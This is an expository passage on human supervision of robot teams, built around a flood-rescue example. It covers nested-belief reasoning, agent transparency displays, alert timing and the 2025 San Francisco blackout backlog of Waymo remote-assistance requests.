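Software can also show the recorded behaviour instead of describing it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, which lets users describe a sequence of events and then finds matching video clips of the agent. The researchers tested it in a simulated highway setting, first to see whether people without specialist training could write the queries, then how people used it to look for faults. For the flood, an operator could ask for clips in which C reached the school without opening the gate. Finding one would show that the "must" was wrong, but even if there were none, C might still do so on the next mission.

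## Asking what robots believe, including about one another

A robot can explain its own choices correctly and still be wrong about what a teammate knows. Suppose drone B is leading an ambulance to the school and will take the road bridge unless someone reports it closed. Rover C reaches the bridge first, finds it under water and broadcasts "bridge closed". B is several kilometres away behind a hill, out of C's radio range, but C's software assumes that B received the message.

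C drives to the railway crossing and waits there to show the ambulance driver where the ground is firm. B keeps leading the ambulance towards the road bridge. The operator's van did receive the broadcast, so the screen shows the bridge as closed. The operator has no reason to think that B missed the broadcast. If the operator asks C why it has stopped, C correctly replies that it is waiting for the ambulance.

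### Writing down who believes what

Logicians describe cases like this with a belief operator. Bel(C, *closed*) means that C believes the bridge is closed, and one belief can go inside another. With ¬ for "not", the state of the team is:

- Bel(C, *closed*): C believes that the bridge is closed.
- ¬Bel(B, *closed*): B does not believe that it is closed.
- Bel(C, Bel(B, *closed*)): C believes that B believes it is closed.

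B may have no information about the bridge, so the statement about B doesn't mean that B believes the bridge is open, which would be Bel(B, ¬*closed*). If B has no information, it only has to add the report to its beliefs when it arrives, whereas a drone whose map marks the bridge as open has to decide whether to trust the report over the map.

C would repeat its warning if it knew that B had missed it, but C believes B knows the bridge is closed. Asking C whether the bridge is closed doesn't reveal this mistake, because C answers correctly. Asking C "Does B know that the bridge is closed?" doesn't reveal it either, because C confidently says yes. The operator can find the mistake by also asking B about the bridge and comparing the two robots' answers. An operator with time for only one question should ask B, because B is about to use the bridge.

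The van can repair the fault only by sending a message to B. Telling C that B missed the broadcast would correct C's belief but leave C out of range and the ambulance heading for the water. A good message to B is "C has found the bridge closed and is waiting at the railway crossing." If B hears only that the bridge is closed, it may waste time trying to warn C.

Psychologists have tested children on the same kind of mismatch since Wimmer and Perner's false-belief task of 1983. An object moves while a character is away, and the child has to say where the character will look for it on returning. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) argues that this test led the field to assume that understanding others means working out what is in their minds from their behaviour alone. The operator can instead ask B directly, because B's software can report what it has stored, but C has to infer what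 B believes while the hill blocks the radio.

### Working out beliefs from possible worlds

Software can answer a question about nested beliefs using a set of possible worlds, which are different ways things might be. For each robot, the software records which worlds that robot can't rule out. The robot believes a statement if the statement is true in all of those worlds.

When something happens, the software updates the set of possible worlds according to who observed the event. It pairs each world in the set with each event that might have taken place, and discards the pairs in which the event could not have happened in that world. This method is called dynamic epistemic logic. *DEL-ToM* (2025) applies it to the false-belief stories that researchers use to test language models.

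Suppose that neither robot has any information about the bridge at first. There are two worlds, one with the bridge closed and one with it open, and both robots consider both possible. Three events then matter. In the real one, C broadcasts and B misses it. C takes it that B heard the broadcast, and B takes it that there was no broadcast. Two worlds and three events make six pairs, but C only broadcasts after finding the bridge closed, so the software discards the two pairs in which C broadcasts and the bridge is open. Four worlds are left:

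| World | Bridge | Event | Worlds C considers possible | Worlds B considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real) | Closed | C broadcasts, B misses it | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Closed | C broadcasts, B hears it | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Closed | No broadcast | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | Open | No broadcast | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

Both queries start in world 1, the real world, which neither robot considers possible. To find out what C believes about B, the software looks up the worlds C considers possible in world 1, which is only world 2. In world 2, B also considers only world 2 possible. The bridge is closed there, so C believes that B believes it is closed. To find out what B itself believes, the software looks up the worlds B considers possible in world 1, which are worlds 3 and 4. The bridge is open in one of them, so B does not believe it is closed.

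This method can express almost anything an operator might ask. For example, if C saw B fly over the railway crossing but didn't learn what B saw, the worlds can represent C's belief that B knows whether the crossing is open. They can also represent beliefs nested without limit. *Social planning for social HRI* (Sonenberg, Miller and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driver and a pedestrian who make eye contact at a junction, so that each understands who will go first, each understands that the other understands, and so on.

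The difficulty is the number of worlds. Twenty facts that might each be true or false give 1,048,576 combinations, and an event that some robots observe and others miss can add several copies of many of them. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) studies how much computation these updates require, using models that allow false beliefs and events that change the world as well as people's beliefs. Planning is even harder. Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists that would bring about a given state of belief.

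### Storing each nested belief as a fact

A simpler method is to keep a list of beliefs. Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, store entries such as "B believes that the bridge is closed" and "B believes that C considers it possible that the crossing is open". They limit how deeply beliefs can be nested and don't allow entries containing "or". This makes the number of possible entries finite, so each can become an ordinary true-or-false fact for a standard planning program.

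A standard planner has no rules about belief, so the conversion adds them to the effects of each action:

1. When an action adds a belief, it also deletes any entry that contradicts it.
2. It adds whatever follows from the new belief. If B believes that the bridge is closed, B also considers it possible that the bridge is closed.
3. When an action deletes a belief, it also deletes any entry that would imply it.
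4. If it is unclear whether an effect takes place, the action deletes the opposite of the effect but doesn't add the effect itself.

The last of these rules would have helped C. Suppose the broadcast has the effect "if B is in range, B believes that the bridge is closed". If C believes that B is in range, it comes to believe that B knows about the closure. If C has no information about whether B is in range, it stops believing that B doesn't know, without concluding that B does. If asked whether B knows, C would then have to answer that it isn't sure. The rule can't help if C wrongly believes that B is in range, or if its engineers left out the condition and treated every broadcast as received.

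The list always takes one agent's viewpoint. Muise and colleagues allow this agent to be an observer with partial information, so it could be the software in the operator's van. *What you get is what you see* (2019) describes a different approach by Huang and colleagues, who built a planner specifically for nested beliefs and gave it a third-person view of the whole team.

The planner represents beliefs as facts, so they can also be goals. The operator could ask for a plan that ends with B believing the bridge is closed, and the planner might have C climb the hill before repeating the broadcast. But Muise and colleagues assume that every possible outcome of an action will eventually happen if an agent keeps repeating it. Under that assumption, "broadcast until B acknowledges" is a valid plan even if C stays behind the hill, where no broadcast will ever reach B. They acknowledge that the assumption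 doesn't really suit questions to other agents.

#### What the two methods cost

Answering a question from the stored list or updating the list takes time that grows as a fixed power of the list's size. The software can also prepare in advance, which can take exponential time, and then look up each answer in constant time. If the list allowed "or", this preparation could take double-exponential time, which quickly becomes impractical. Muise and colleagues report that their planner solved several standard test problems more efficiently than other planners that handle nested beliefs.

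Some useful statements no longer fit. "B believes that either the road bridge or the railway crossing is closed" can't be an entry, and neither can "B knows whether the crossing is open", because that means B believes it is open or believes it is closed. Engineers have to work around each of these by hand. Muise and colleagues point out that many standard planners can't handle "or" in ordinary facts either, so adding nested beliefs doesn't reduce what those planners can express. The entries also can't represent unlimited nesting, as between the driver and the pedestrian.

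Most of the questions in the bridge example take the form "Does B know this?", so a robot could answer them quickly from a stored list. The list works less well when a robot has seen a teammate look at something but has not seen what the teammate found.

### How many beliefs there are to ask about

Suppose the team consists of the operator, the three robots and the ambulance crew. For a single fact, such as the state of the bridge, there are five beliefs at depth one, because each of the five agents can have one. At depth two, each of the five can have a belief about any of the other four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 chains, such as "C believes that B believes". At depth three there are 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The total is

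5 + 20 + 80 = 105 belief chains per fact

The count leaves out immediate repetition, such as "C believes that C believes", because it is equivalent to "C believes" in the logic that Muise and colleagues use. It includes "C believes that B believes that C believes", which is a different claim.

A map with 30 roads and buildings would have 3,150 chains, or 12,750 with a fourth level. The planner's list is even longer because each link can be either "believes" or "considers possible", and each chain can end in "closed" or "not closed". That makes 1,460 possible entries for the bridge alone. No operator could read even the 105 chains for every fact on the map, so it makes sense for the software to calculate a chain when the operator asks about it rather than display them all.

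### Robots that keep track of each other's beliefs

#### Learning from overheard orders

Robots can learn a lot about their teammates from overheard radio messages. In *Multi-modal Belief Updates in Multi-Robot Human-Robot Dialogue Interactions*, Briggs and Scheutz wrote rules for turning what a robot sees and hears into beliefs about other agents. If an operator orders one robot to go somewhere, every robot that hears the order infers that the robot addressed has the goal of being there, and that the operator wants to know that it heard the order and to be told when it arrives.

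In a laboratory test of the rules, one operator worked with a small quadrotor drone and a ground robot. The operator sent the ground robot to a point called alpha and told the drone to follow it. When the operator asked the drone where it was going, it replied that it was going to alpha with the other robot. The drone had inferred this from overhearing the ground robot's order. It didn't adopt alpha as its own goal, so it kept following the ground robot instead of flying ahead. When the ground robot reached alpha, it reported its arrival without being asked.

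Briggs and Scheutz also explain why a robot sometimes needs a belief about the operator's beliefs. Suppose the ground robot reports that it is at a certain point, and the drone is there but can't see the ground robot. "I don't see it" is a useful correction only if the operator believes the drone is at that point. Otherwise, the drone also has to say where it is.

The rules assume that everyone tells the truth, and the software looked only one step ahead when drawing conclusions. Under the rules, an order creates a need to know whether the other robot heard it, which an "okay" satisfies. Statements such as C's "bridge closed" create no such need, so these rules alone would not have made C wait for a reply from B. The demonstration shows that the rules can run on real robots, but it was a single short dialogue. Briggs and Scheutz had not yet run their planned experiment comparing operators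 whose robots did and didn't model beliefs.

#### Disagreeing about what will work

Teammates can also disagree about which plans are possible. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) describes a robot and a person making a drink. The robot fetches a mug or a glass, and the person makes coffee or pours orange juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person thinks any combination will do. The robot can wait for the person to choose and then fetch the right container. It can also explain the rule, or announce that it expects coffee.

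Each possible world in this system contains a set of rules about the task, and each agent ranks the worlds by how plausible they are. The ranking lets agents recover from false beliefs. In the simpler method, a drone that was certain the bridge was open would have no possible worlds left after a message that it was closed. With a ranking, the drone falls back on the most plausible world that fits the message. The ranking can also represent someone who doesn't trust the robot and keeps their old belief.

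The robot's software chooses what to do by looking ahead up to three physical actions. It predicts what the partner would do given the partner's beliefs, then scores that action by what the robot expects would really happen. A small penalty on communication keeps the robot from talking when waiting would work just as well. If an action would surprise the partner, the software makes the robot explain first.

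Zhang and Williams tested the system on pairs of simulated agents in four kinds of task, including search and rescue. They compared it with a baseline program that assumes everyone shares its beliefs. Pairs that modelled each other's beliefs failed less often than baseline pairs at every time limit, and succeeded more often when they had enough time to calculate. This was expected, because many of the tests gave the two agents different beliefs. The results are good evidence that tracking those differences can prevent wrong moves, but the tests involved no people.

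The calculation took longer the more the agents' beliefs differed. Some pairs also got stuck, and one possible reason was that an agent wrongly believed its partner was about to act. C has the same problem at the railway crossing, where it is waiting for an ambulance that isn't coming. Zhang and Williams suggest letting an agent take its next best action after a long wait. But their system would not have dealt with the missed broadcast itself, because it assumes every agent observes every action and hears every answer.

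#### Reading intentions from movement

Robots that can't exchange messages may still be able to see each other move. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025) describes robots that divide up tasks without communicating. Suppose three robots have two tasks, one of which needs two robots. Any of the three could be the one that works alone, so each robot keeps a probability for each of these three possibilities. It updates the probabilities by watching which task each robot seems to be approaching.

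The robots reason at several levels. A robot starts with its own position and what it can see of the others. At higher levels, it also works out how its movements look to them and what they can infer about each other. It then chooses movements that bring it closer to completing its task and make its intention clear. In one laboratory run, three robots started with two equally distant meeting points and took exaggerated paths towards one of them so that each could tell where the others were heading.

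Bramblett and colleagues compared this higher-order reasoning with two simpler methods. In one of them, each robot considered only its own situation, and in the other, it also considered what it saw of its teammates. The simulations covered three kinds of mission:

| Mission | Team size | Trials | Result of higher-order reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet at one of several points | 2 to 5 robots | 50 for each combination of robots and points | Higher success rate, and little decline in larger teams |
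| Go to separate tasks | 2 to 5 robots | 50 for each team size | Higher success rate, and little decline in larger teams |
| Share out 20 to 45 tasks | 2 to 8 robots | 150 for each team size and method | Little difference with two robots, but faster and with less duplicated work with four or more |

The robots knew where all the tasks were and what kind of sensor each teammate had. They worked in an open area of 30 by 30 metres in simulation and only 4 by 5.5 metres in the laboratory. C would have learned nothing from the method about a drone behind a hill. Bramblett and colleagues also offer a proof that higher-order reasoning makes a robot's estimates more stable, but it assumes that the errors average out to zero, which they don't if every robot has the same outdated map and so errs in the same direction.

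An exaggerated path that is clear to another robot may also confuse the operator, because people expect robots to move efficiently towards their goals, as Leahy and Siu noted. An operator who sees C swerve off the direct route may mistake the signal for a steering fault.

None of these works reports operators asking robots about nested beliefs in the field. Briggs and Scheutz came closest, with an operator who questioned a drone in a laboratory about what it was doing and where it was going. These works therefore provide no direct evidence that asking "Does B know?" helps an operator find a fault sooner.

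### Explaining something to a particular listener

Robots also need beliefs about the operator. Suppose C has to take the railway crossing because the road bridge is under water and the footbridge is too narrow. The operator knows about the road bridge but thinks C could use the footbridge. A medic can see how narrow the footbridge is but hasn't heard about the road bridge. To explain its route, C needs to tell the operator that the footbridge is too narrow and the medic that the road bridge is under water.

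Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, turn this into a definition. A statement α explains β to listener *i* if

[α]*ᵢ* (Bel(*i*, β) ∧ ¬Bel(*i*, ⊥))

The brackets mean "after *i* revises their beliefs to include α", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. An explanation is something that makes the listener believe what is being explained while their beliefs stay consistent. For the operator, α is "the footbridge is too narrow" and β is "C has to take the railway crossing".

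An older definition in logic requires an explanation to be consistent with what the listener already believes. If the operator believed that the road bridge was open, "the road bridge is closed" would not count as an explanation. Shvo and colleagues let the listener give up the old belief, as an operator with an outdated map needs to do.

BDI software can trace an action back to the beliefs behind it, but the trace doesn't show which of them the operator is missing. For that, C needs a model of the operator's beliefs. With such a model, it can also notice a disagreement and offer an explanation before anyone asks. Shvo and colleagues show how a wrong model spoils the explanation in three ways, which would look like this at the river:

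- C wrongly believes that the operator hasn't heard about the road bridge. It explains both obstacles, and the operator has to listen to something they already know.
- C confuses the operator with the medic. It explains that the road bridge is closed, and the operator still wonders why C doesn't use the footbridge.
- C wrongly believes that the operator already understands the route. It explains nothing.

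Saying nothing is probably the most likely mistake in a busy van. Software can easily record that a warning appeared on the screen, but not that the operator read it. If it assumes the operator believes every displayed warning, it makes the same mistake as a robot that treats every broadcast as received. C could ask the operator what they know, as Shvo and colleagues suggest for explainers in general, but each question takes up the operator's time. Shvo and colleagues also point to work by Sreedharan and colleagues on explanations that suit several possible listeners at once. For C, that would mean mentioning both obstacles whenever it isn't sure what the operator knows.

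The definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. "A tree has fallen across the footbridge" would also make the operator believe that C has to take the railway crossing, even if it were false. Shvo and colleagues treat truthfulness as a separate requirement, which an explanation meets if the explainer believes it. They also prefer explanations that are short and plausible. A robot with an outdated map can give an explanation that meets all these criteria and still convinces the operator of something false. Shvo and colleagues' account is formal, and they do not test it on people or robots.

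### When an answer about beliefs misleads

#### Old information

C's beliefs about B can go out of date without C receiving any sign of it. For example, C might believe that B doesn't know about a warning, and be wrong once drone A flies within range of B and passes it on. Muise and colleagues do not model teammates who act unobserved, so their planner keeps a nested belief until some action in its own plan changes it. The operator therefore needs to know when and how C formed the belief. "B acknowledged the warning at 14:02" is much better evidence that B knows than "C sent B the warning at 14:02", but a simple list of beliefs would contain the same entry for both.

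#### Perfect reasoning

In the possible-worlds method, every agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose B has received a reading that the river is at 3.2 metres, and its map puts the deck of the bridge at 3 metres. A perfect reasoner would conclude that the bridge is under water. B won't if its program has no rule for comparing the two numbers, but C's model of B may still include that conclusion. The definition by Shvo and colleagues allows for listeners with limited reasoning, such as an operator who has read both numbers without comparing them, but someone still has to work out which conclusions a given operator will draw.

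#### Beliefs that come in degrees

Robots often calculate probabilities, and people also treat beliefs as a matter of degree. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to watch a player walk through mazes and collect coloured keys from closed boxes. Only the player knew what was in the boxes. Participants rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). When the player needed a blue key but walked past a box, for example, participants thought it unlikely that the player believed the key was inside.

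A probabilistic model that inferred the player's goals and beliefs from these movements had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings, compared with 0.64 for a purely logical model that could output only true or false. Part of this gap arose because the logical model was also given the contents of the boxes, while people had to infer them. Still, people often gave ratings between true and false, and software that reduces every belief to yes or no loses that information.

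Certainty falls with each relay in a chain. Suppose C calculates a 90 per cent chance that B heard the warning, and a 90 per cent chance that B, having heard it, passed it on to A. The chance that A received the warning this way is 81 per cent, and one more relay with the same odds would lower it to 73 per cent. Software that treats each likely step as certain would report to the operator that the last robot knows, however long the chain is. A more useful answer would give the probability or identify any unconfirmed step.

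#### How deep people can follow

Ying and colleagues tested only beliefs about the world, not beliefs about other beliefs. Bramblett and colleagues gave their robots three levels of belief, but none of these works measured how many levels a person can follow while supervising a team, so they give designers no tested limit.

An interface can often spare the operator from untangling a nested belief by reporting the event behind it. For example, it can report "B has not acknowledged C's warning about the bridge" instead of "A believes that C believes that B believes the bridge is closed." The first message is easier to read, and the operator can respond to it directly by sending B the warning again.

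## Choosing what to show before the operator asks

The flood operator questioned C only because it failed to turn north. When every robot seems to behave normally, the operator has no reason to ask anything, so the interface has to show some information unprompted. It can't show everything, because an operator reading about A isn't watching C.

### Three levels of information

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort what an interface can reveal about a robot or other software agent into three levels. They drew on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which also has three levels. When drone A flies back to the van for a battery, the interface might show:

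| Level | What the interface shows | Drone A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed actions | Has six streets left to search; flying to the van for a battery, then back |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | Battery at 28 per cent, limit 30; B is busy; the van has a charged battery |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and its uncertainty | Back over the streets in 8 to 12 minutes; finished between 15:45 and 16:05 |

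The rescue boats leave at 16:00. A single estimate of 15:55 would look safe, but the range shows that A may finish too late, so the operator might decide to free B.

In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues don't think an interface always needs all three. When the operator is in a hurry, the first and third may be enough. To decide whether to send B to the streets, the operator needs to know that A is leaving and when it will be back, but not what A's battery limit is.

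All of this information depends on the robot's own beliefs. In the third minute of the flood search, C's third level would have reassured the operator with a wrong prediction that C would reach the school on time. Its first level would have been more useful, because a line on the map would have shown C's route crossing a bridge that the operator already knew was closed.

### Putting the levels on the screen

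Routes are easier to draw than the reasons for the software's choices. In FLEX-IT, a prototype that Chen and colleagues describe, a proposed route appears as a dashed line and becomes solid once the operator confirms it. To show reasons, Kilgore and Voshell suggested making a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it can reach the target, and using its opacity to show how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. The operator can then see at a glance why the software passed over the nearest vehicle. They also proposed drawing fuel as a set of blocks with a red line at the refuelling limit. For A, the blocks needed for one more street would be below the line.

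Predictions are harder to display, because people misjudge probabilities. A rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it improves the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest ranges or graphics instead of bare percentages, though they say research hasn't established which display is best. They also advise military designers to show the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take bigger risks when trying to avoid a loss. In the flood, that advice could backfire, because an operator who reads "Four of six streets searched by 16:00" could easily forget the people in the other two.

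Rovira and colleagues coloured each piece of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which fell as the information aged. When the task became demanding, performance dropped less for people who had the colours than for people who didn't. C's entry for the bridge could have been red because it came from the morning's map. Another design packed five kinds of evidence about risk and trust into one icon. Chen and colleagues thought that the icon would take a long time to learn and that two different states could look almost identical.

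### What operators did with more information

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to direct a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software agent. For each mission, the agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Every participant worked through eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

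Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency. Workload and response times did not, although earlier research had found that transparency increased both. The rise in performance matters more than the rise in trust, because more trust isn't an improvement in itself when an agent is wrong in three missions out of eight. Chen and colleagues had warned that transparency should lower trust in an unreliable agent. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports user tests of two interfaces based on their model, one for infantry working with a ground robot and one for managing a mixed team of vehicles. In these tests, greater transparency helped people adjust their trust more appropriately and improved the team's performance.

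Showing uncertainty had less consistent effects. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that it did not raise trust any further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles, performance improved when the display included uncertainty, but usability seemed to fall. A designer who relied on usability ratings might therefore remove uncertainty information that improved performance.

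### When a reason helped and a time stamp didn't

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied complacency, here meaning accepting an agent's wrong suggestions. In their first experiment, 60 people each supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot while watching camera feeds for threats. Over three missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 detours, six of which were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from a commander's messages.

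Wright and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the suggestion. The second also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the suggestion, the reason, and how many hours ago the agent had received the report.

| Information shown | Average number of wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | People who accepted none of them | People who accepted all six |
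|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 2 | 6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 9 | 0 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 6 | 2 |

When RoboLeader gave a reason for a suggestion, people could check that reason. If it suggested a detour because of a possible bomb but the commander had reported the area clear, people could see that the detour was unnecessary. Wright and colleagues added the age of the report to make people think harder about the information, but it had the opposite effect.

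They suggest that the extra information either overwhelmed people or was ambiguous. The second explanation fits the results better, because workload ratings did not rise. The display didn't indicate whether a four-hour-old report was still reliable, and people who couldn't decide may have deferred to the agent.

In the second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people had other information to use. Adding the age of the report was again associated with worse performance, and people decided faster. Differences between individuals also mattered more than in the first experiment.

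Neither experiment tested showing people predictions of what would happen, so they leave open whether the third level of the transparency model encourages complacency. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, warn that people are unlikely to notice a swarm's failure after it has performed well from the start. An agent that makes one mistake in a hundred suggestions could therefore be harder to supervise than RoboLeader.

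Leaving out all time stamps would be a mistake, because the age of C's map mattered. An interface could make the comparison for the operator: "C's map from this morning lists the bridge as open. B reported it closed one minute ago." The convoy experiments didn't test a display like this, but with it the operator wouldn't have to guess when information is too old to trust.

### Deciding when an alert is worth the interruption

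In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003) describe software from SRI International that compares events with a team's plan and alerts the person in charge. They distinguish the value of information, which is how much it would help with a decision, from the value of an alert, which also depends on how disruptive the interruption would be. Information has no value if the person already knows it, but an alert about it can still be worthwhile if the person may have forgotten it and is about to make a decision that depends on it.

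They thought it unrealistic to calculate these values exactly, so the software uses rules and thresholds that engineers and users can adjust. The version for army units had these default settings:

- It reports a late team member only after a delay of 30 seconds.
- It reports a team member as out of position only beyond 150 metres.
- After an alert about a team member, it holds back similar alerts about the same one for two minutes.
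- After 12 minutes, it stops counting an old alert as a reason to hold back a new one, because the person may have forgotten it.

It can also merge related alerts about several subordinates into one alert about their unit.

In the flood, software like this could have compared C's plan, which required an open bridge, with B's report that the bridge was closed. A crude filter might have suppressed the alert because the operator already knew about the closure. But the operator didn't know that C still planned to cross, so the software has to estimate whether the operator knows about the conflict, not just the closure.

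SRI's version for robot teams detected nine kinds of event, including a robot that was stuck, moving away from its next waypoint or about to collide with something. It could send different alerts to the robot and the person. When a robot lost sight of its target, it needed an alert at once, but the person could wait to see whether the robot found the target again. By default, the software also raised an alert when a robot had not reported for five seconds. This alert would have drawn attention to C behind the warehouses if the van had lost contact with it too.

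#### How many alerts people received

Wilkins and colleagues tested the army version on a simulated battle. Over 90 minutes, the software received more than 45,000 events and gave the battalion commander 73 alerts, about one every 74 seconds. The researchers and their military experts judged fewer than 10 per cent of the alerts unwanted, and none of the highest-priority ones. For comparison, they cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86 per cent of alarms were false.

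These are judgements of the alerts themselves. Wilkins and colleagues did not measure whether the software improved commanders' decisions, and they had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would make someone switch it off. They report that the robot version caught all the important situations, but they give no rate of unwanted alerts.

The software also has very little evidence of what the operator knows. It relies mainly on a history of the alerts it has issued, and is designed as if the operator is aware of the recent ones. Requiring the operator to acknowledge the most serious alerts would help, although people can click a button without taking in the message.

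### Robots that ask for attention

A BDI robot can also monitor its own beliefs and tasks for anything the operator should know. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* describes agents that label each task as pending, active, successful or failed. CAN, the programming language the researchers extended, did not record these labels. It dropped a task the same way whether it had succeeded or failed, so the operator couldn't tell which had happened.

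The agents' estimate of progress can also fall. In one example, an agent is 75 per cent of the way through a plan when an action fails. It switches to a longer plan, and the estimate drops to 40 per cent. On a progress bar, the drop could look like a fault unless the interface also showed that the agent had changed plans.

To direct the operator's attention, designers write rules that give a robot a new task when it forms a certain belief. In the researchers' example, a drone with a failing engine lands and parks itself. Once it believes it is parked, it adopts the task of sending its position to a human teammate. It doesn't adopt the same task again while still working on it, which avoids some repeated alerts. Robot A could have a similar rule to tell the operator when it leaves streets unsearched and believes that no other robot has taken them over.

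These agents don't calculate whether a goal is at risk, so designers have to foresee which beliefs signal that risk. The researchers used software to check a 44-state model of the example and confirmed that the drone would always adopt the reporting task once it believed it was parked. They did not test whether the reports helped people.

Such a rule would not have stopped C, because C believed that the bridge was open and had nothing to report. Monitoring software in the van could have detected the conflict, because it had both B's report and C's plan. But the software can't detect a fault that only A's sensors register until A reports it. A team therefore needs both robots that flag their own problems and software that compares what they report.

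### Freezing the task to test a display

Designers can test whether a display gives operators an accurate picture with Endsley's situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT). While the operator works in a simulator, researchers freeze the task at an unpredictable moment, blank the screens, and ask what is happening and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

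If they froze the flood search just before the operator asked C about its route, they could ask:

| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What is A doing? | Circling over a roof, waiting for someone to confirm that a shape is a person | A's request is too easy to miss |
| Which crossing will C use? | The road bridge | The display shows the closure but not C's route |
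| What does C believe about the bridge? | That it is open | The operator takes the van's map for C's map |
| Has C acknowledged B's warning? | No | The display treats sent messages as received |
| Where will C be in two minutes if nobody intervenes? | At the water | The display doesn't connect C's route with the closure |

An operator could correctly report that the bridge was closed but still get the second question wrong by expecting C to turn north. Researchers could repeat the test with another display and new operators, who wouldn't already know the answers.

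Wright and colleagues asked 18 questions while each mission was running, presenting them as requests from the commander. This avoids stopping the task, but people can look for the answers on the screen, and replying takes time away from supervising. Freezing the mission prevents both problems, but it relies on people's memory and isn't possible during a real rescue.

Operators can answer questions about a situation correctly and still make bad decisions. In the first convoy experiment, people who saw the age of reports scored higher on questions about their surroundings than people who saw only the reasons, yet they accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. A test of the flood display should therefore also count how many operators stop C in time.

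### Showing information or waiting for a question

Operators often spend less time on robots' reasons if the robots show them only when asked. Suppose an operator supervises three robots and reads each one's reason once a minute, taking three seconds per reason. That uses nine seconds of every minute, or 15 per cent of the operator's time. If the operator instead asked each robot for its reason once every five minutes, and each exchange took ten seconds, the average would be six seconds a minute.

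But waiting works only if the operator can tell when to ask and there is still time to act on the answer. An interface should also keep something on screen if the operator will predictably need it again and again. For the flood search, this suggests:

| Information | When to show it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot's goal and route | Always | The operator needs it constantly and can read it at a glance |
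| C's route crosses a bridge that B reported closed | At once, as an alert | C will soon reach the water, and the operator may not think to ask |
| When A expects to finish | Always, with an alert if the range passes 16:00 | The need is predictable, but it becomes urgent only near the deadline |
| Why A chose a new battery over landing on a roof | On request | The operator will rarely need it, and it takes longer to read |
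| C's full list of beliefs | On request | It is far too long to read during the search |

Some information is urgent but takes a while to explain. SRI's software handled this by keeping the alert short and letting the user open it for details. For rover C, the alert could be "C is heading for the closed bridge", next to a stop button. The operator could stop C first and then read about the two conflicting reports.

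## Handling more requests than the operator can answer

Even a well-timed alert doesn't help if the operator is still working through earlier ones. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis then sent requests for help to the company's remote staff faster than the staff could answer them.

### The San Francisco blackout

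When a junction's traffic lights lose power, Waymo's cars treat it as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, that a "concentrated spike" in these requests had created a backlog.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 17:00, requests rose far above their usual level, and some cars stood at dark junctions until they received a reply. Waymo suspended service at about 17:55. Waymo did not explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed.

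City officials questioned the company at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, published a summary with its own figures, some of which overlap with Waymo's:

| Figure | Who gives it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 7,000 | Waymo, in its statement | Dark signals that its cars crossed that day |
| 829 | Waymo, in its filing | Cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 23:00 |
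| 1,593 | Waymo, in its filing | Stops there of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage |
| Over 1,500 | SFCTA | Cars that stalled |
| At least 63 | SFCTA | Occasions when someone had to retrieve a car by hand |
| 40 minutes | SFCTA | Delay to an ambulance |

If Waymo's count is right, only 829 cars were in the area, so 1,500 can't have stalled. SFCTA may have counted stops as cars. Waymo's count of stops also includes those caused by traffic jams and other drivers, so it doesn't measure how many cars were waiting for an answer. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The remaining stops number at most 63, which matches the city's count of retrievals.

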